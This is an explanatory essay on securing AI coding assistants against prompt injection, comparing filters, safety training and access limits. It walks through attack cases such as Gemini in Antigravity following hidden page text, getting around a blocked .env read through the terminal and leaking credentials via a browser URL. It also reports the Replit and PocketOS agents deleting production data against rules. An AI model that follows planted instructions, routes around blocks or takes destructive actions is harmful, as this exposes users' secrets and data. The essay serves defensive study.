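# Can AI coding assistants be secured by filtering, or only by limiting their access?

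## What can a coding assistant reach, and how can that access be abused?

An AI coding assistant is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and uses other tools for a software developer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the assistant searches the project, edits files and reruns the tests until they pass, often while the developer does something else.

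A coding assistant reads a lot of text written by strangers, including web pages, bug reports and other people's code. It usually also has access to the developer's files, passwords and network connection. Security researchers have shown many times that a stranger's text can make an assistant act against its user, and engineers disagree about what to do. Some want models and automatic checks good enough to stop the attacks. Others doubt that any such check can be good enough and would rather remove the access that makes an attack worthwhile.

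### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its requests and can refuse them. In Anthropic's glossary for its own product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

The model and the harness work in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's assistant. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working environment, and the developer's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to act, such as reading a file, running a command or opening a web page. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns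 a final answer, and a single request from the developer can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The appending step matters for security because once the assistant has opened a web page, the page's text is in the same prompt as the developer's request, and the model chooses its next tool call based on the whole prompt. Codex attaches a role to each message to indicate how much weight it should carry, but the model only takes that role into account as more information, and the software does not enforce it.

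### The developer's own access

In many setups, a coding assistant's tool calls can by default reach whatever the developer can. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes build tools, scripts, and package managers, which download other people's code. Developers can also connect outside services.

In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team points out that coding assistants run with the same permissions as their users, and that developers' computers commonly hold things worth stealing, such as cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other computers, and source code. Some of these secrets are in the project folder itself, in a plain text file called .env where programmers keep the passwords an application needs.

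Assistants are given this access partly because they need it. An assistant that tests its own work has to run code it has just written, so it must be able to run arbitrary code, as NVIDIA acknowledges.

Products differ in their default restrictions. When a developer has Claude Code ask for approval at each step, it asks before its file tools go outside the project folder. Anthropic describes that boundary as a permission prompt, so a command the developer approves can still write anywhere the developer's account can. Claude Code also has a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network a program can reach. The developer must turn it on, and according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands inside it can still read credential files by default. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions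 configured. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, starts in a sandbox with network access off.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the model reads as data contains instructions that the model then follows. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about the problem since September 2022, named the attack but says in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that he did not discover it. His simplest example is a translation app that pastes whatever the user types after the words "Translate the following into French". If the user types a request to forget the translation and write a pirate poem, there is a good chance that the model will write the poem.

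He modelled the name on SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them because it inserts the visitor's text into its own command. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent defence, because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

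In prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker is a third party who may never touch the user's machine. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into something its maker forbids, such as giving a recipe for napalm. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection, because an embarrassing answer looks like the vendor's problem.

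Hostile text can reach a coding assistant through a code repository, a proposed change to one, the project's history, a file of instructions meant for assistants, the reply of a connected service, or even an email. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recounts a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which an email to a company's support desk automatically became a ticket in its bug tracker. When a developer asked the assistant Cursor to look at the ticket, it at least sometimes searched the code for a secret token and sent it out.

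Exfiltration is sending private data to someone who should not have it. Any web request can do this, because the requested address can contain the data. Data can leak this way when an image loads or when the user clicks a link.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) names the three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the model fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison argues that one must be removed because nobody knows how to reliably stop a model from following planted instructions.

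A single tool can give an assistant all of these abilities. Willison's example is a connector that links assistants to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. In 2025, the firm Invariant Labs showed that an assistant using it could read a public bug report that anyone might have filed, look into the user's private projects, and publish what it found in a public proposal for a change.

Removing access to private data is often impractical because that access is the reason for having the tool. In reply to Zenity, Cursor's makers recommended connecting only to services that carry trusted content. Willison thinks this is hard to achieve because untrusted content can enter in so many ways, and he usually recommends cutting the outbound channel. Engineers of the Chromium browser have applied similar reasoning since 2019 through their "Rule of 2", which allows a piece of code to combine at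 most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

### A worked case: Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around its Gemini models, in November 2025. About a week later PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, published a demonstration of an attack on it. Willison (2025) reported the demonstration on 25 November in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*.

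PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that starts with a routine task. A developer who wants to connect an application to Oracle business software finds a guide online and gives the assistant the link. PromptArmor has placed instructions halfway through the guide, in one-point type. They ask for cloud credentials and samples of the developer's code, on the pretext that a helpful tool needs them.

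Gemini read the page and followed its instructions. It gathered code from the project and then tried to open the .env file, which held the credentials. By default, Antigravity bars the model from any file on the project's .gitignore list, which names the files that developers keep out of shared copies of their code. Because .env was on that list, the built-in file reader blocked the attempt. Gemini then requested a terminal command that prints a file's contents, and the harness ran it because the restriction did not cover terminal commands.

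The data left through a web browser. Antigravity can start a subagent, a helper run by a model, that operates a browser to let the assistant look at the application it is building. Gemini put the code and credentials into a web address and had the subagent visit it. The browser was restricted too, to a list of allowed sites, but Google's default list included a public service on which anybody can create an address and log every request to it. The visit went through, and PromptArmor read the credentials in its log.

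No person approved any of this. PromptArmor had accepted the settings Google recommends at installation, which let the model determine when a plan or command needs human review. A developer watching closely might have stopped it, but one of the product's main features is a screen for running several agents at once and checking on them occasionally.

PromptArmor staged its demonstration with the optional browser feature switched on and does not report how often the attack works. The demonstration does show that the attack could run from start to finish on default permissions. PromptArmor also found three other ways to exfiltrate data that did not need the browser, and Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* described five weaknesses. In May 2025, Embrace The Red had reported vulnerabilities to the makers of Windsurf, the editor on which Google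 based Antigravity, and it later found that Google's version had not fixed them. Google warned users about exfiltration when they first opened the program, and listed such attacks as known issues that it was working to fix.

Both of the restrictions that failed were access limits of a sort, enforced by code but too loose, so the case is not a simple win for access limits over trust in the model. Those who favour limits will answer that Google should have set them properly, while those who favour filters will say a decent check would have noticed cloud credentials on their way to a logging service.

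### Hostile text and honest mistakes

In an August 2026 entry in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison distinguishes two dangers that people often confuse when arguing about coding assistants. An assistant may do damage by accident, such as by deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database, or because somebody planted instructions in what it reads. He worries more about planted instructions.

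A check's success rate is worth less against attackers than against accidents. If a check catches 99% of dangerous actions, it works very well against accidents, because the developer suffers only about a hundredth of the harm. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. Independence is a crude assumption, because an attacker learns from failures and a defender may notice a long run of odd web pages. Still, the calculation shows why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security.

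Theft and damage also need different remedies. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo a bad edit, but nobody can undo the theft of a password. An assistant with no outbound connection cannot leak a secret, but it can still wipe a folder. The trifecta is a rule about theft, and Willison notes that where tool calls can destroy things, exposure to malicious instructions may be enough by itself to cause harm.

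In practice, the two can combine. PromptArmor's hidden text supplied the goal, but Gemini appears to have found the detour through the terminal on its own after being blocked. Developers value the same persistence when a build fails.

### Four kinds of remedy

*Prompt rules and training* work on the model itself. A prompt rule is a restriction written in the model's instructions, such as never sending credentials to a website. Training makes the model less likely to follow commands it finds in a web page. Both protect the developer only as long as the model complies, and Willison disparagingly calls the use of prompt rules "prompt begging".

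*Filters* assess whether a text or an action is dangerous based on its content, so they can be wrong. A filter could have scanned the Oracle guide before Gemini read it, or inspected the browser request before the harness carried it out. Many filters are classifiers, which are models trained to sort inputs or actions into allowed and blocked. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. The classifier replaces a person who approved each step. That person also judged actions by their content, and became less attentive as the requests piled up.

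*Access limits* are restrictions that code outside the model enforces, regardless of what the model decides or whether an action looks malicious. The operating system can hide the credentials file from every program the assistant starts. Egress control can restrict which outside addresses those programs contact. Both apply least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its present task needs. After the Antigravity case, Willison recommended an access limit: letting assistants see only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gets little.

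*Control of data flows* aims to let the assistant keep its tools while restricting which data can influence its actions. An assistant could read the Oracle guide and use the credentials, but nothing in the guide could determine where the credentials go. Willison regards CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, as one of the few credible attempts at this. He also endorses a principle from a paper on design patterns for such systems, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

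### The two positions

The argument for removing access starts with the assistant's loop, which gives the model its user's requests and strangers' text in one stream. Nobody can prove that the model will always tell them apart. Training and filters make mistakes less likely, but an attacker chooses the input, can retry, and needs to succeed only once. A boundary in the operating system holds whatever command the model runs, so the developer doesn't have to predict the attack. The companies that sell assistants accept much of this argument. Anthropic has written that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", and OpenAI restricts internet access for its own staff's copies of Codex. In June 2026 OpenAI also began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

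Those who favour filtering argue that developers want an assistant that can install packages, read documentation and use their accounts. Even Willison reports getting "enormous value" from running one with as few restrictions as possible. If safeguards are tiresome, they argue, people will switch them off or approve everything without reading it. They therefore think a classifier should be compared with a tired human, and Anthropic reports that its classifier would have stopped far more harmful commands than human reviewers refused. Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts against three recent Anthropic models in auto mode succeeded.

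On this view, a coding assistant can safely meet all three conditions of the trifecta if the model rarely follows a stranger's instructions and a separate check catches it when it does. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it, and asked for more independent confirmation.

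## Can a language model be relied on to obey its instructions?

The case for removing access depends on the claim that nobody can guarantee a language model will keep to its instructions. That is weaker than saying models often disobey. If a model ignored the planted commands in 999 hostile web pages out of a thousand, the claim would still hold. The usual argument for it has four steps:

1. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
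2. The model learned in training which parts of the sequence to follow, and no code enforces the choice.
3. Learned behaviour has exceptions that the trainers did not intend.
4. An attacker can search for the exceptions and reuse whichever ones work.

Putting instructions and data in a single sequence would be harmless if ordinary code separated them. An email program also receives one stream of characters, and it reliably tells the address lines from the message because a programmer specified where one ends and the other begins. A language model has no such rule inside it. The harness marks where a web page starts and stops, and if the harness is well built, the page's author cannot forge the marks. But the model's response to a mark depends on the same learned numbers as its response to every other token. The disagreement is therefore about how reliable that response can become and how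 easily attackers can find the cases where it fails.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, a command with an empty slot for the visitor's text, such as "find the customer named ...". The program supplies that text separately from the command, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a name to search for. The programmer does not have to guess what attackers will try.

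The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar fix for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that many security professionals with a background in websites make this mistake. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The developer has no empty slot to put the CV in, because the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, or highlight which part is data, but David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection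 as thoroughly as SQL injection.

He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. The term comes from Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that had permission to write in a directory where its owner also kept billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

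A coding assistant fits the description of a confused deputy well, because it can use the developer's access to carry out a request from a web page whose author has no access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the requester's permissions as well as its own. But a model blends the requests it reads into one prompt, so when it produces a tool call, there is no dependable record of who asked for what. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and says the risk can only be reduced.

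He therefore advises designers to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the assistant's tools, and then to constrain those tools with ordinary code. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would drastically restrict coding assistants, because they read strangers' text in a great many of their tasks. An assistant that had just read a public bug report would have no more access than the member of the public who filed it.

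David C argues from how models work and offers no measurements. His argument is good evidence that developers lack anything like a parameterised query, but it gives little indication of how often a well-trained model treats data as instructions.

### Training a model to rank its sources

The simplest way to make a model favour its user over a web page is to add a rule to the prompt, but training works better. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise the application developer's system message, then the user's messages, then the results of tool calls.

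The researchers used two kinds of training examples. To teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to write the same poem as it would for the whole request. To teach it to ignore conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. For web pages, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that fooled the first, put those injections in search results, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore them.

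The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack the researchers had left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking to an untrained model in its system message was much less effective. But the trained model refused more harmless requests on two test sets designed to provoke that error, and Wallace and colleagues conceded that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

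They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile, a simplification that suits a search engine better than a coding assistant. A developer who asks an assistant to set up a project wants it to follow the installation steps in the project's README file, even though a stranger wrote them. The poisoned Oracle guide in PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity was this kind of document. An assistant can know that a guide ranks below the user and still not know which of its steps the user would want.

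Model makers still train models to rank sources because rules in the prompt are neither stable nor guaranteed to hold against hostile text, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). Ordinary training conversations reinforce the ranking, since the model follows the system message in nearly all of them. If a harness mistakenly labels a stranger's text as privileged, this training makes the model more likely to follow it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, up from three or four in earlier published recipes, and penalises serious violations more heavily during training.

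### Judging a speaker by style

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence about what goes wrong inside a model when an injection succeeds. It found that models judge where text came from largely by how it sounds, even when it is labelled with a different source.

The researchers started with an attack designed to expose this. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, then act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model imitate the target's reasoning style in a passage explaining why a harmful request was acceptable, then put that passage in a user's message. On a standard set of 313 harmful requests, this succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all plain requests and standard jailbreaks. A batch of forgeries with absurd arguments worked almost as often as the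 plausible ones. One argued that the model may explain cocaine synthesis because the user is wearing a green shirt. When the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

They also tried forged reasoning on an agent with access to a command line and a .env file. They asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload the file. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except one, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

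Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal activity using probes, which are small classifiers trained on that activity. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in five different labels in turn, marking it as a system message, user message, reasoning, answer or tool result. They then trained a probe to identify the label from the model's activity. Because the passages were identical across labels, the probe could learn only how the labels affected that activity.

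In a short conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. In a larger test on four models and 200 real conversations, text written in the style of a user still scored 76–88% "user" when it carried a tool label.

The last experiment put one command to send out a file inside 212 different wrappers, some of which simply announced that the following text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text. Since the command never changed, a filter that recognised dangerous commands would not explain the difference.

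Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising familiar attacks, and that the boundary between roles "does not exist" in a model's internal representation. The second claim is a little too strong, because a tool label did move the probes' readings somewhat, in one model from 99.7% "user" to 87.6%. The probes need access to a model's internals, so they cover only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ. But the finding makes it less surprising that a model can refuse a plain injection nearly every time and then obey the same command in different wording. A vendor can train against forged reasoning once it knows about it, but the researchers worry that attackers will then find another style.

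### Failures without an attacker

A model trained to follow instructions can also disobey them when nobody is trying to make it do so. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing a coding assistant from Replit when it wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, and that the assistant had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze cannot have removed the assistant's write access to the live database, because the assistant could not have deleted the data without it.

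In April 2026 a similar accident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to track bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account of its founder, Crane. On Friday 24 April the assistant Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore that weekend was three months old.

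The written rule barred the assistant from running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. (Git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code.) Crane says the rule matches Cursor's documented instructions and his project's rules. But it doesn't literally cover what happened, because a deletion request to a hosting company is not a git command. A person would probably have understood the rule's intent. People who write prompt rules have to rely on the model to do the same, since they can't list every destructive action in advance.

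The deletion went through because the assistant had found an access token, a string that works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular actions, so this one could also delete production volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the request was authenticated and that the company's system carried it out as it would any other. Tom's Hardware quotes the company explaining that a deletion made through its website could be undone for 48 hours, while one made by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by software, and it recovered PocketOS's data.

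Both assistants produced contrite explanations when their users asked what had happened, and Replit's included a claim that it had panicked. Crane calls his assistant's explanation a confession and draws heavily on it, but it is only more model output, generated afterwards from the same conversation. It can show which rules were in the prompt but is poor evidence of why the model broke them.

Two accidents cannot show how often assistants disobey, and people hear about such cases because the losses are large. They do show that an assistant can break a written rule if it still has the access to do so. Scanning for hostile text would not have helped in Crane's case, because there was none. A check on each action might have stopped the deletion, and a token that could only edit domains would certainly have stopped it, whatever the model or a checker decided. According to TechSpot's *AI coding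 agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. In his post he calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". But he had also wrongly believed that the token he stored had narrow powers.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Some researchers have tried to prove that failures like these are unavoidable. Three results are often cited, and each depends on assumptions that matter for coding assistants.

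Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a trained model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's distribution over sentences, P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the share of P₋ before anyone types a prompt. Training can make α tiny. But each sentence in a prompt that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the share of P₋, just as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. If each such sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are, then roughly (1/β) × ln(1/α) sentences make the two shares equal. Even if α is one in a billion, four or five sentences are enough when β is 5, and a few more make the model behave almost entirely like P₋.

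Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, a small chat model from Meta. They could not extract a real P₋, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the bad side of agreeableness and fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicts.

The theorem assumes that the badly behaved part of a model stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt gets. These conditions are missing from the summary sometimes given, that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be triggered by some prompt. The proof does not show that a current coding assistant contains such a part for, say, uploading credentials. Wolf and colleagues also prove that when well-behaved text comes first, the attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the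 length of that text. An assistant's standing instructions can be long, but a web page carrying an attack can be long too.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) begin their analysis of filters with Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every possible script into harmful and harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks every script it cannot understand. Such a filter may let nothing harmful through, but it will block harmless scripts as well.

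Their second result does apply to messages of limited length. Suppose a planted instruction tells an assistant to shift every letter of a password three places along the alphabet before sending it. The filter receives only gibberish, and the attacker shifts the letters back. If the filter must block encoded secrets too, but has no information about which codes the recipient can reverse, then any message might be a forbidden one in code, so the filter must allow either every message or none.

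This assumes the model can apply any encoding it is given, which is reasonable for an assistant that can write and run programs. However, Glukhov and colleagues say the result covers only filters that look at output, not those that also see the input. In a coding assistant, the instruction to encode the password may be in a web page that the filter can read. An assistant's makers can also block it from sending unreadable text to unfamiliar addresses, without having to decode the text.

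Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that gets around filters by splitting a harmful request into parts that look innocent. A model might refuse to write a program that secretly records keystrokes, but a user can ask in separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that logs keystrokes, and a function that sends a file. The attacker has to know how to put the pieces together, and the researchers concede that this is not always the case. They conclude that developers should treat this as a security problem and use access control to keep untrusted inputs away from sensitive tools and data.

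The most technical of the three results comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for the result of squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes:

r^(2^t) mod n

An attacker can use a time-lock puzzle to get a harmful request past a filter. Solving the puzzle requires squaring a number t times modulo the product of two secret primes. The attacker, who chose the primes, has a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to do all t squarings in order. The attacker encrypts the request using the answer as the key, then hides the encrypted text in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with time for the squarings recovers the request and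 carries it out, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues prove that some model exists which no such filter can protect. They built that model to look for hidden puzzles, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. But they point out that contrived flaws have become real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars from an Ethereum contract through a weakness that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. For a coding assistant, the nearest realistic case is a planted file that contains an encrypted script and a request to unpack and run it. But the unpacking would be a tool call, which the harness could detect and block.

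Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters on a model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. It concerns outputs whose harm is hidden in a puzzle. Some real outputs may resemble this, such as a long business plan with a subtle bias, but an upload of a credentials file to an unknown server is much easier to recognise.

None of the three proofs gives a failure rate for any product, so a vendor can accept all of them and still say that its filters work well enough. The proofs do undercut any promise that a model or a filter will never make a mistake. They do not apply to a sandbox, because it does not evaluate content.

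### People are fallible too

A common reply is that companies already trust people, who also disobey instructions and fall for fraudulent emails. Nobody demands proof that an employee is incorruptible, so it seems unfair to demand the same proof for a coding assistant.

This is a fair answer to anyone who insists on certainty, but a weaker one to anyone who wants limits on access, because companies also limit what their employees can do, even those they think are honest. A bank may require a second signature on a large payment, and a new engineer may wait months for the password to the production database.

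Models also differ from employees in ways that help an attacker. Someone who wants to trick an assistant can often rehearse in private against the same model, thousands of times, then use the successful wording against every developer who runs that model. Practice on one clerk is less useful for tricking another. A clerk can also phone the manager to check a strange order, whereas a model receives the order and any supposed confirmation through the same prompt unless the harness stops to ask the user. But vendors, unlike employers, can train a model on a newly discovered attack and update every copy. This shortens the life of each attack, though it does not help the developers who met it first.

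### Could a new kind of model separate instructions from data?

The argument from a single sequence applies to language models as people build them today, but they might build them differently. Wallace and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models could use special internal representations for text of different ranks. *ASIDE* (2025), by Egor Zverev and colleagues, presents one such design. An ordinary model converts a given token to the same list of numbers wherever it appears. ASIDE rotates those numbers for every token that the surrounding software has labelled as data, so "delete" in a web page enters the model in a different form from "delete" in the user's request. Ye and colleagues mention several related designs.

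This improves on marks at the start and end of a passage, because the distinction is present in every token and an attacker cannot remove it by choosing different words. But the rest of the model still has to learn from examples how to treat rotated tokens, and what it learns may have exceptions, like any other learned behaviour. Ye and colleagues propose using their probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents the source of text or merely teaches it to recognise more attack patterns. A design that passed that test on large models and then withstood determined attackers would seriously challenge the pessimists.

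A coding assistant that ignored every instruction in the data it reads could still be misled by false statements there. For example, an attacker might write on a web page that a certain package is the official way to connect to Oracle's software. An assistant that believes this false claim will install the attacker's code while doing what its user asked. Some designers have therefore stopped trying to make the model immune, and use ordinary code outside it to control what untrusted data can affect.

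## How well do filters and safety training stop attacks?

Somebody has to attack a filter to measure how often it fails, because a proof that no filter is perfect doesn't show whether a particular one misses one attack in ten or one in a million. Researchers and vendors have run many such tests since 2024, and the same defence has often looked almost perfect in its makers' tests and almost useless in other people's. Much of the difference is due to how hard the testers tried to break it.

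### How the defences work

An input filter is usually a small model that reads incoming text before the assistant's main model. Developers train it to tell injections from harmless text using examples of both. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, used about 61,000 harmless samples and 15,700 injections, including some in the form of emails, log files and source code. When the assistant fetches a web page, the filter checks it, and the harness withholds anything labelled as an attack. Because the filter is small, it adds little delay or cost. A variant called DataFilter reads the user's request alongside the page and tries to remove only the planted instructions, so the assistant can still use the rest.

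Marking keeps the page's content but makes its origin more obvious to the model. Spotlighting, a technique Microsoft uses, labels or alters outside text so that it looks different from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, in case the model is no longer following it. Both techniques add little overhead and rely on the model responding to these cues.

Safety training changes the model itself. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, for example, teaches a model to rank its sources of instructions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes two more examples. In StruQ, ordinary software puts instructions and data into separate channels, and developers train the model to follow only the instruction channel. In SecAlign, developers train the model to prefer responses that carry out the user's task over responses that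 obey planted text.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A filter can miss an attack or block harmless text. Many filters score each text, and the operator chooses the score at which the filter blocks it. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so reducing both errors at once requires a better filter.

Because attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one in every 10,000 texts an assistant reads is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile texts but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 texts, the developer would get about 100 false alarms and usually one real one, and many people would stop reading the alarms at that rate.

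Li and Liu built a benchmark called NotInject to measure false alarms. They looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of them. People then checked that the sentences were harmless. Each of the four open-source filters they tested labelled more than 40% of the sentences as attacks. One of them, ProtectAIv2, also flagged "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", the kind of question programmers often ask, apparently because the filter gave "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence. Two other products, Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3, rarely raised false alarms but missed too many real attacks.

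NotInject is deliberately hard, so a developer would not see 40% false alarms in daily use. Newer filters also do better on it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false-alarm rates ranging from 0% for LLaDA-Guard to 10.62% for Granite on the sentences with three trigger words. But a filter that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on NotInject, so a low false-alarm rate is good evidence for a filter only if it also misses few attacks.

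To fix this, Li and Liu fed their filter every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word the filter flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless samples using those words and retrained the filter. The new version, later published as PIGuard, averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject.

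Some errors happen because the filter has no information about what the assistant is for. Copty and colleagues point out that a security team may want an assistant to analyse injected text, while a travel-planning assistant should never follow it. When they added a written profile of the assistant's purpose to a DataFilter-style defence, its rate of successful protection rose from 78% to 85%.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

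The easiest way to test a defence is to run a published list of attacks against it. Anyone can repeat such a test, but the list contains attacks that worked against older systems, and the people who built the defence may have seen it. A real attacker who fails will try something else. Testers imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they design against the particular defence and revise after each failure.

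*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The fourteen researchers had no obvious interest in making vendors look bad, since they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

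Their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro show both kinds of error. They tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks such as handling messages and booking travel. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard one, while the adaptive attack was an automated search with up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Defence added | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
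|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed by about half, even though it was designed to reduce false alarms. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. None of the filters in this table comes close to being both safe and usable.

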